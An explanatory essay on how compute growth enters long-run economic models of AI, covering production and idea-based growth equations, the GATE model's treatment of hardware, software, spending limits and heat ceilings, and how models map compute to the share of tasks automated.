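# The role of compute growth in long-run economic models of AI

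## Compute and the parts of a growth model

Economists explain long-run growth with small systems of equations that link output to machines, workers and ideas. Compute, the capacity to carry out calculations, has a special role in models that include artificial intelligence (AI) because it lets machines do work that people once did, in both ordinary production and research, and because firms can buy more of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the resulting feedback loop in the documentation for its simulation model GATE. Investment pays for compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested.

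Economists who include this feedback in their models still get very different results, from growth slightly above its historical rate to output that multiplies many times within a few decades. The results depend on how compute enters the model, how strongly output responds to it, and over what horizon.

### What compute measures

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure the size of a computing job in total FLOP, and the capacity of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second or per year. *GATE* (Erdil, Besiroglu, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP per year.

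Training creates an AI model by running a program that works through large amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to improve its answers. Inference is any use of the finished model. Training compute is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once and can then copy the weights freely, while inference compute is a recurring cost, because each running copy needs its own time on a chip. Developers can substitute one for the other to some extent, for instance by letting a smaller model work longer on each problem. In *GATE*, ten to a hundred times more inference compute makes up for a training run ten times smaller, but only within limits. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes a third use, experimental compute, which AI developers spend on testing research ideas.

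Progress also comes from better algorithms and training data, which let the same chips achieve more. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by software efficiency (S), which is how much each unit of raw compute achieves relative to a base year. Hardware efficiency (H) is the compute that one dollar of new hardware provides. A unit of effective compute therefore costs 1/(H × S) dollars, so doubling both H and S cuts the price to a quarter. Software improvements also raise the effective compute of chips already installed, whereas hardware improvements affect only new purchases.

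Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Software progress is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software efficiency in training rises about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the growth in training compute by this best guess implies that effective training compute grows about fiftyfold a year, with a range from tenfold to 250-fold when only the uncertainty about software is counted.

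A single multiplier also leaves out two complications. The first is that software gains can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some measured software progress may therefore be a by-product of larger training runs. Tadepalli raises the second complication, that efficiency is different from capability. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher at OpenAI, as some number would if research effort could simply be added up. The same doubt applies to replacing a strong model with many copies of a weak one.

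### Output, capital and labour

A production function is a rule that gives the output of an economy from its inputs. A common version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, chips), and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. The exponent α is the elasticity of output to capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. In competitive markets firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, so α also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third.

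Capital accumulates when people save part of each year's output and turn it into new capital faster than old capital wears out. Labour does not accumulate this way because people cannot turn output into workers, and this limits how much growth saving can produce. With α at one third, doubling capital raises output and saving by only 26 percent, but it doubles the amount of capital that wears out each year. Growth from saving alone therefore fades. Sustained growth in output per person requires something else to rise, which in the standard model is A.

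A given rise in TFP increases output more when α is larger, because higher productivity leads to more saving and more capital, which adds to output again. With a constant population, long-run output growth equals TFP growth divided by (1 − α). TFP growth of 1 percent a year thus gives output growth of 1.5 percent when α is one third. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys growth models with advanced AI, including the case where machines can do everything that workers do and only natural resources stay fixed. If resources earn 5 percent of income in that case, α rises to 0.95, and the same 1 percent of TFP growth supports output growth of 20 percent a year. With no fixed input, α reaches one, diminishing returns disappear, and saving alone can keep the economy growing.

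### Ideas and researchers

The model so far leaves TFP growth unexplained. Most later authors model it with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 work on research-driven growth, and Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains the reasoning in plain terms. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. A million workers can use a spreadsheet program that was written once, but each of them needs a computer. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them.

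In symbols, and leaving out a constant, the growth rate of TFP is R^λ / A^β. R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ falls below one when researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so that each further percentage gain in productivity takes more effort than the last. For TFP growth to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate, which gives the central result:

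growth of TFP = (λ/β) × growth in the number of researchers

With a constant number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research within the model drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the percentage by which the level of technology eventually rises when research input rises by one percent. Jones reports that US data fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1, which puts the returns at about one third. If the number of researchers grows by one percent a year, this supports TFP growth of about a third of a percent a year.

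Actual US growth per person has been much faster, at around 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of the growth since 1950 to rising population. The rest came from more schooling, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase forever. If Jones is right, growth will slow in the coming decades unless something new takes over the work of researchers.

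Compute could do the work of researchers, and unlike the number of human researchers, it grows with investment. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years.

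Suppose that people still carry out ordinary production while machines do all the research, and that the stock of machines grows in proportion to output. Better technology then raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines improve technology. If returns to research are below one, each round of this loop adds less than the last, and long-run growth still requires a growing population. The multiplier on population growth rises, however, from λ/β to λ/(β − λ), or from one third to one half with Jones's figures. If returns are above one, each round adds more than the last, and growth speeds up even with a constant population.

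An input that grows with output has a historical precedent. Before industrialisation, people were such an input, because more food supported more people, who then had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek point to Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which uses this mechanism to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years.

### Two elasticities

The elasticity of output to compute is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by one percent and nothing else changes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the relative price of an input falls by one percent, buyers raise its relative quantity by σ percent. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Some authors use a parameter ρ instead, and Trammell and Korinek give the conversion σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

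The usual way to put σ into a production function is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula becomes X^a × Z^(1−a). Let X be compute and Z human labour, both starting at 1. Output then also starts at 1, and the weight a is the initial elasticity of output with respect to compute. Suppose compute grows a hundredfold while labour stays the same. If σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, the bracket is 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. The table adds the other cases, including a weight of 0.02, which is closer to computing's current role in the US economy, where information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of GDP.

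| σ | Output if a = 0.5 | Elasticity of output to compute afterwards | Output if a = 0.02 | Elasticity of output to compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The effect of a one percent rise in compute depends almost entirely on the starting elasticity. σ matters much more for a hundredfold rise, because it determines whether the elasticity falls towards zero or rises towards one as compute grows. At σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, even infinite compute could not raise output above 2.

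Experience with computers so far suggests a low elasticity of output with respect to compute. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Growth of 2 percent a year over fifty years multiplies output per person by 2.7. Even if transistors caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be only about 0.05. Jones attributes this to weak links, which are tasks that limit total output because other tasks cannot replace them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the opposite case, in which compute can do all essential work and output eventually rises linearly with compute and labour.

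Published values of σ can refer to different things. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for σ between capital and labour as a whole, but the σ in their own model applies between tasks. The two differ once firms can change the automated share, the fraction of tasks in a sector that machines or AI do instead of people.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

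Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and modest differences in the rate become very large over time.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 17 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14 | 2,620 |

Growth is explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year. It is hyperbolic when the growth rate keeps rising in such a way that output in the equations becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose that output starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent a year, and that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. After 25 years output is 2 and grows at 4 percent. After 40 years it is 5 and grows at 10 percent, after 45 years it is 10 and grows at 20 percent, and in year 50 it is infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the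 date only shows that the equations leave out some limit. An economy on a hyperbolic path can grow at ordinary rates for decades, and growth can be explosive without being hyperbolic. Some authors nonetheless call hyperbolic growth "explosive", or a "singularity".

Double-exponential growth lies between the two, with a growth rate that itself rises exponentially but output that stays finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek find it when machines become good substitutes for labour in production and technology keeps improving at a steady pace. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. If returns to research are one third, it brings a burst of progress during a period of heavy investment in machines, and then only a moderately higher long-run growth rate. Growth could also stay bounded if experiments must be run in sequence, because beyond some point more machines would not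 help. When machines can do both production and research, the semi-endogenous model gives hyperbolic growth under most assumptions. This holds even if natural resources stay fixed, as long as their share of income remains small.

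## How spending becomes computing capacity

At about $30,000 for an H100, one dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year of computing capacity. *GATE* starts from this figure and uses a few equations to convert yearly spending into usable compute. In the model, research raises the capacity that a dollar buys, rapid expansion raises costs, old chips wear out, and waste heat limits how much hardware the world can run.

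### Research spending

GATE's equations for hardware and software efficiency have the same form as Jones's equation for TFP, with research spending I in place of the number of researchers:

growth rate of H = θ × I^λ / H^β

The constant θ sets the overall pace. Software efficiency S follows the same rule with its own constants.

The default λ is 0.14 for both technologies, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent. λ is this low because it is the product of two small exponents. Data on the chess program Stockfish suggest that progress responds to human research effort with an exponent of about 0.4, and the model assumes that effort responds to spending with an exponent of about 0.35. The default β is 0.08 for hardware and 0.32 for software. A tenfold improvement in hardware therefore slows later hardware progress by 16 percent, while a tenfold improvement in software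 slows later software progress by half. In the long run, one percent more research spending raises hardware efficiency by 1.8 percent and software efficiency by 0.44 percent.

GATE also sets a maximum for both hardware and software. It multiplies each growth rate by the fraction of the possible improvement that remains, counted in powers of ten. By default, hardware can improve 100,000-fold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. After a thousandfold gain, two of the five powers of ten remain, so hardware improves at two fifths of the rate that the research equation alone would give. The hardware maximum is based on a physical estimate of the least energy that today's type of transistor needs per operation, and it assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and chips that last ten years. The software maximum is much more speculative, with a default of a 10,000-fold gain and a range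 from 50-fold to 100 million-fold.

### Purchases, wear and heat

Let Q be the stock of compute in FLOP per year. It changes according to

yearly change in Q = H × (hardware bought, in dollars at list price) − 0.3 × Q

The depreciation rate of 30 percent is based mainly on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics processors ran for an average of 2.8 years before failing. At this rate, half of any set of chips is gone after 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. How long chips stay in use also depends on how scarce new ones are. Meta, for example, has decided to keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it cannot get enough new servers.

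Effective compute is C = Q × S, which gives

yearly change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + (new capacity) × S

Doubling S doubles C immediately, but H affects C only through new capacity. Suppose firms spend just enough to keep the stock constant, and then H doubles. If spending stays the same, the stock eventually doubles, but only as new chips replace old ones. It is 26 percent above its starting level after one year and 78 percent above it after five.

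Firms pay list price only if they expand slowly. Chip factories and their equipment take years to build, so GATE makes the cost rise faster than the pace of expansion. If firms add capacity at a yearly rate of x times the existing stock, they must spend

[(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] / 8

times the value of that stock at list price. The 2 is an adjustment time in years, based on how long chip factories take to build, and the 4 is the authors' judgement that compute is harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they use an exponent of 2.

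| Capacity added per year, relative to the stock | Effect on the stock | Cost relative to list price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Shrinks | 1.3 times |
| 30 percent | Stays constant | 2.3 times |
| 100 percent | Doubles in a year | 10 times |
| 140 percent | Triples in a year | 18.5 times |

These adjustment costs look too high for recent years. GATE combines initial spending of $200 billion a year with an initial stock of only 10²⁸ FLOP per year, worth $10 billion at list price. The formula makes the stock grow at a realistic rate, one that would multiply it by 2.7 in a year, but about $187 billion of the $200 billion goes to adjustment costs. Epoch AI's later count of chips implies a stock about twenty times larger at the start of 2025, partly because GATE deliberately sets its initial stock about ten times below earlier estimates, on the view that AI could not use all of the theoretical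 capacity. With the larger stock and the same budget, the formula gives growth of 7 percent a year, whereas the actual stock tripled. Epoch AI advises readers to trust GATE's qualitative behaviour more than its numbers.

AI firms could expand so cheaply partly because they took over factory capacity that other industries had been using. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how AI firms outbid smartphone makers for production slots. Once little of this capacity remains to take over, growth requires new factories, which makes GATE's steep costs more plausible.

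The last limit is heat, which reduces usable compute to Q / (1 + Q/C_L), where Q is compute before this limit and C_L is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year. Nearly all of Q is usable when it is far below C_L, and half is usable when it equals C_L. Usable compute cannot exceed C_L, however much hardware is added. The value of C_L assumes that chips are as efficient as physics allows and that their energy use is limited to 1 percent of what the Earth radiates into space, which is about a hundred times what humanity uses now. The ceiling applies to raw compute, so software can still raise effective compute after the world reaches it.

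### Measured growth

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is roughly 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year at the H100 speed used in GATE. If installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of the H100-equivalents were running by then. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, without subtracting retired chips.

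Epoch AI finds that sales of new computing capacity rose about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock of capacity is the sum of past purchases, so its growth will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year if this trend holds. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

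Training compute for the largest models has grown fivefold a year, faster than the world's stock of AI compute. Developers' training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computation explains most of the remaining growth. Training runs can outgrow the world's stock only while leading developers take a rising share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have around 80 percent of it within five years, and after that their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's.

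The 49 percent yearly growth in hardware efficiency is an average, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI measures efficiency by dividing the total performance of the chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Efficiency rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years, a slower rate of 32 percent a year. These figures use the chips' peak speeds, which can differ from the useful work they do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

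Estimates of software progress disagree far more. Epoch AI collects published estimates with error ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and the collection's author gives tenfold as a best guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources with estimates around three- to fourfold. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay fixed. Much of the disagreement is about what to include, since the tenfold guess also covers better data and the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

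| | GATE's starting value (2025) | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of hardware efficiency | 32 percent a year | 49 percent a year since 2023 |
| Growth of software efficiency | 2-fold a year | 10-fold a year (range 2 to 50) |
| Stock of AI compute | 10²⁸ FLOP per year | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year (end of 2025) |
| Spending on AI compute | $200 billion a year | Close to $1 trillion a year (2026) |

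If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, it would reach GATE's default limit of 10,000-fold in four years, so either the limit is too low or the current pace is temporary.

### Compute growth and AI's share of spending

Spending on AI compute equals AI's share of output multiplied by output, and each dollar buys H units of capacity. If purchases grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, because older chips become a small and constant fraction of it. Depreciation makes the stock smaller but does not change its long-run growth. Leaving adjustment costs aside, this gives

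growth factor of compute = (growth factor of AI's share) × (growth factor of output) × (growth factor of H)

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. World output grows 3 percent a year, so the share of output spent on AI rises by a factor of 1.65 a year. Better hardware adds a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the three factors, 1.65 × 1.03 × 1.49, gives 2.5, which matches the measured annual growth in sales of new capacity. The rising share contributes the most, and economic growth contributes almost nothing.

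The share of world output spent on compute is now almost 1 percent, and it cannot rise forever. At the present pace it would pass 10 percent in less than five years and reach 100 percent in a little over nine. Once the share stops rising, compute grows only through output growth and hardware progress, by a factor of 1.03 × 1.49 = 1.53 a year. With the slower hardware progress of the long-run record, the factor is 1.36. Compute growth therefore falls from 150 percent a year to about 50 percent or less, even if firms keep spending the same high share of output. Once hardware stops improving, compute can grow only as fast as output.

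Software progress multiplies these figures while it lasts. If it doubles effective compute each year, as GATE assumes at the start, effective compute grows fivefold a year while the share rises and threefold a year afterwards. The slowdown could be sharper because software progress may itself slow when compute growth does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most measured software gains to methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute.

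Compute would grow faster if the economy did, since spending on compute rises with output when its share of output is constant. If AI raised output growth to 30 percent a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.30 × 1.49, or about 1.9, each year without any further rise in that share.

### How far away the heat ceiling is

GATE's ceiling is about 300 million times the stock at the end of 2025. The table shows how long the stock would take to reach that ceiling at constant growth, and includes the low and high ends of GATE's range for the ceiling. The low end assumes that computing uses as much energy as humanity uses today, and the high end assumes that it uses all the energy the Earth radiates.

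| Growth of compute per year | Years to 8.6 × 10³⁴ (low) | Years to 2 × 10³⁸ (default) | Years to 5 × 10⁴¹ (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (share rising) | 13 | 21 | 30 |
| 1.53-fold (share stable, hardware +49 percent) | 28 | 46 | 64 |
| 1.36-fold (share stable, hardware +32 percent) | 39 | 64 | 89 |

At the present pace, a ceiling more than a thousand times higher would be reached only nine years later. If AI's share stopped rising, the wait would more than double. The date therefore depends more on how long AI's share keeps rising than on the exact physical limit.

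These dates are probably too early for the default ceiling, because hardware efficiency would reach its maximum first. If efficiency grew 49 percent a year from its late 2025 level, it would reach that maximum, 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, in about 26 years. A stock of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP per year would then still cost $2,000 trillion at list price, and replacing 30 percent of it each year would cost $600 trillion, more than five times current world output. An economy that grew 3 percent a year and spent a tenth of its output on chips would need about 135 years to afford those replacements. The default ceiling therefore matters mainly if AI makes the economy grow much faster. A stock at the low ceiling would cost less than $1 trillion at the same efficiency.

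### Power, chips and money

In practice other limits come much sooner. Power was the most common one in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, but they also do more per dollar, so each dollar of AI chips still needs about as much electricity. Power demand therefore grows with spending. Seven more years of 70 percent growth would multiply it about fortyfold, from a level already in the tens of gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

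By 2026, the supply of chips had become the tightest limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, needs two to four years to build a new factory, and TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Prices reflect the shortage. The price of some types of memory rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and renting an H100 chip cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although newer chips do far more computation per dollar.

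How much more production AI firms can take over from other uses depends on the component. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic chips. AI firms might therefore be able to take over plenty of logic production from phones and computers, but CNAS is less optimistic because TSMC's most advanced lines in volume production, which the newest AI chips need, have run near or above full capacity since late 2025.

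The companies also disagree about how long the shortage will last. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix, a large memory maker, has said that the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Both companies have reason to be cautious about expanding, since chip makers that expanded during earlier booms suffered heavy losses when demand fell.

Money may become the next limit. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion, around two thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects that US developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later. Together these projects require about $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. That share is larger than in the canal, railway, electrification, highway and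 telecommunications booms.

This projection is large, but it implies a marked slowdown in spending growth. Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. If their spending kept growing 70 percent a year, it would total about $45 trillion over the six years after 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection leaves about $9 trillion for the same period, or growth of about 19 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the companies also invest abroad and in things other than AI. If spending grew 19 percent a year and hardware efficiency rose 49 percent a year, compute purchases would grow about 1.8-fold a year, which is much closer to the pace with a stable share than to the current pace.

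The five companies can no longer pay for the expansion from their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their combined investment to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the date in the third quarter. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. This gives them access to more money but ties long-term debt to equipment that loses value quickly. At GATE's depreciation rate, only 22 percent of a set of chips is still in use after five years.

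Epoch AI's publications differ on how soon compute growth will slow. In its overview of trends, Epoch expects rapid scaling to continue through 2030, but it is more doubtful in its analysis of frontier developers. Once those developers use most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require total AI investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. It does not predict a sudden stop, because even constant spending would buy better chips each year and keep adding to the stock of compute for years.

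## How models turn compute into automated tasks

More computing capacity raises output in these models only if AI can use it for work that people did before. A compute-based model therefore needs a rule that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. This rule is one of the assumptions that affect the results most, and there is little evidence for it.

### GATE's automation function

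In *GATE*, tasks form a line from the easiest for AI to the hardest, and the size of the largest training run determines how far along this line AI can work. The rule has three parameters. The initial automated share, f₀, is the fraction of tasks that machines can already do. T is the effective training compute that AI needs in order to do every task. The gap, G, is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where the automated share starts to rise and the point where it reaches 100 percent. If E is the effective compute of the largest training run, in total FLOP, the automated share between those two points is

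f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + G) / G

Below this range the share stays at f₀, and above it the share stays at 100 percent.

The default values are roughly f₀ = 10 percent, T = 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP and G = 6. With these values, the automated share starts to rise at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 90/6 = 15 percentage points.

| Effective training compute (total FLOP) | Automated share | Fall in the tasks left to people |
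|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 10 percent | – |
| 3 × 10³¹ | 25 percent | 17 percent |
| 3 × 10³² | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| 3 × 10³³ | 55 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 70 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 × 10³⁵ | 85 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 × 10³⁶ | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The first and last tenfold increases in compute each add 15 percentage points to the automated share, although the last takes 100,000 times as much additional compute. If compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the automated share therefore rises by the same number of points each year. When effective compute grows fivefold a year, the share rises by about 10 points a year. If growth slows to threefold a year because AI's share of spending has stopped rising, the share still rises by about 7 points a year. Automation speeds up only if the growth rate of compute increases. The economic effects can still accelerate,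 because the same 15 points remove a sixth of the remaining human tasks at the start and half of them near the end.

All three parameters are estimated indirectly. T comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from the computation done by brains and by evolution. GATE's range for T is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which effective compute would take eight years to cross if it grew tenfold a year. GATE sets the initial share at 10 percent, which makes the model reproduce the small share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s. Its estimate of the gap starts from predictions that AI could automate a substantial share of work within a decade, and the paper describes its evidence as weak.

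The gap is a fraction, 55 percent by default, of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and T. A higher T therefore makes full automation later and more gradual. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 22 percentage points to the share of tasks automated if T is 10³³, but only about 11 if T is 10⁴¹.

### Inference and digital workers

An AI model can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer, for instance by producing many candidate solutions and choosing the best. GATE includes this by multiplying the size of the training run by ι^(1/m), where ι is the factor by which inference compute per task increases and m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. With the default m of 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that uses a hundred times more inference compute per task can do the same tasks as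 a model trained with 10³¹ FLOP.

At the default maximum ι of 100,000, a training run counts as about 300 times larger, so a run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough to automate every task, instead of 3 × 10³⁶. For tasks beyond this limit, more inference doesn't help, and developers have to train a larger model.

Inference compute also determines how much work AI does on the tasks it can do. In GATE, the number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to replace one human worker. A digital worker needs 10¹⁵ effective FLOP per year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. The low figure comes from early programs that recognised printed characters. The high figure is about thirty times an estimate of what the human brain computes in a year, because GATE assumes that AI will be less efficient than the brain. The table shows how many digital workers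 one H100 chip could run with 2025 software.

| Position of the task in the ranking | Running cost of one digital worker (FLOP per year) | Digital workers per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 170,000 |
| 40 percent | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 7,500 |
| 55 percent | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |
| 70 percent | 2 × 10²¹ | 15 |
| 85 percent | 4 × 10²² | 0.7 |
| 100 percent | 10²⁴ | 0.03 |

These figures apply when the training run is large enough for the task. If the run is too small by some factor, the compute needed to run each digital worker rises by that factor to the power m. The task at the 70 percent position needs a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With a run ten times smaller, each digital worker needs a hundred times more compute, or about seven H100s instead of a fifteenth of one. A larger training run is worth its fixed cost if firms want many digital workers on difficult tasks, but extra inference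 is cheaper if they need only a few.

A count of digital workers means little unless the task is specified. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have run almost 7 billion digital workers on the task at the 55 percent position, but only 600,000 on the hardest task. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI alone had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks. By October 2026, Epoch AI expected the current expansion of computing to support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

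Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At GATE's starting values, better hardware and software make a digital worker only about 2.6 times cheaper each year. But the cost falls much faster for tasks that current models can do only with extra inference, because larger training runs also remove the need for it.

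### Whether the ranking of tasks has an upper end

The gap parameter comes from an earlier model in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The paper estimates the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this takes four tenfold increases in effective training compute, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but he considered anything from one to eight tenfold increases plausible.

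Davidson's evidence on the size of the gap was mixed. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more increases of that size would cross the gap, or about five tenfold increases in total. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested about two tenfold increases. The gap could exceed five if AI has to learn long tasks by practising them in full, since a month-long task is about 260,000 times as long as a ten-second one. It could be smaller if firms find it so hard to automate part of a job that AI has little effect until it can do nearly all of it.

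Davidson expected human investment alone to increase effective training compute about threefold per year, which would take eight years to cross his 10,000-fold gap. Epoch AI's current best guess is fiftyfold growth per year, which would cross it in less than two and a half years.

Davidson and GATE assume that a finite amount of compute is enough for every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat this as an open question. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by the compute a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a frontier, which moves up the ranking at a constant percentage rate. Restrepo's model also gives each task its own compute requirement.

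In Korinek and Suh's bounded case, task difficulty has a maximum, and the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in GATE. People start with 39 percent of tasks, and this share falls to zero in 20 years in one scenario and in 5 years in another. In the unbounded case, task difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum. Each tenfold increase in compute then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some tasks always remain. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the human share shrinks by 1 percent a year and is still 24 percent after 50 years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the first tenfold increase would add only 0.4 percentage points to the automated share, compared with 15 in GATE.

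Under business as usual, output eventually grows about 2 percent a year and wages keep rising. In the bounded scenarios, output eventually grows 18 percent a year, but wages collapse to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

Growth can still be fast if the ranking of tasks is infinite, so the thickness of the tail can matter as much as whether it ends. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, long-run output growth is twice the rate at which the human share shrinks, up to a maximum of 18 percent. If compute growth automated more than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output would eventually grow as fast as under full automation. If it automated more than 18 percent, wages would also collapse.

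The argument for an upper limit on task difficulty is that the human brain has finite computing power, so the tasks people can do must have finite difficulty. The argument against a limit is mainly social. Korinek and Suh point out that societies may reserve some work for people, such as that of priests and judges, even if machines could do it. Their fourth scenario combines the two ideas. AI automates many tasks within a few years, but a long tail of tasks remains for people. Wages collapse and then recover after about nine years, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

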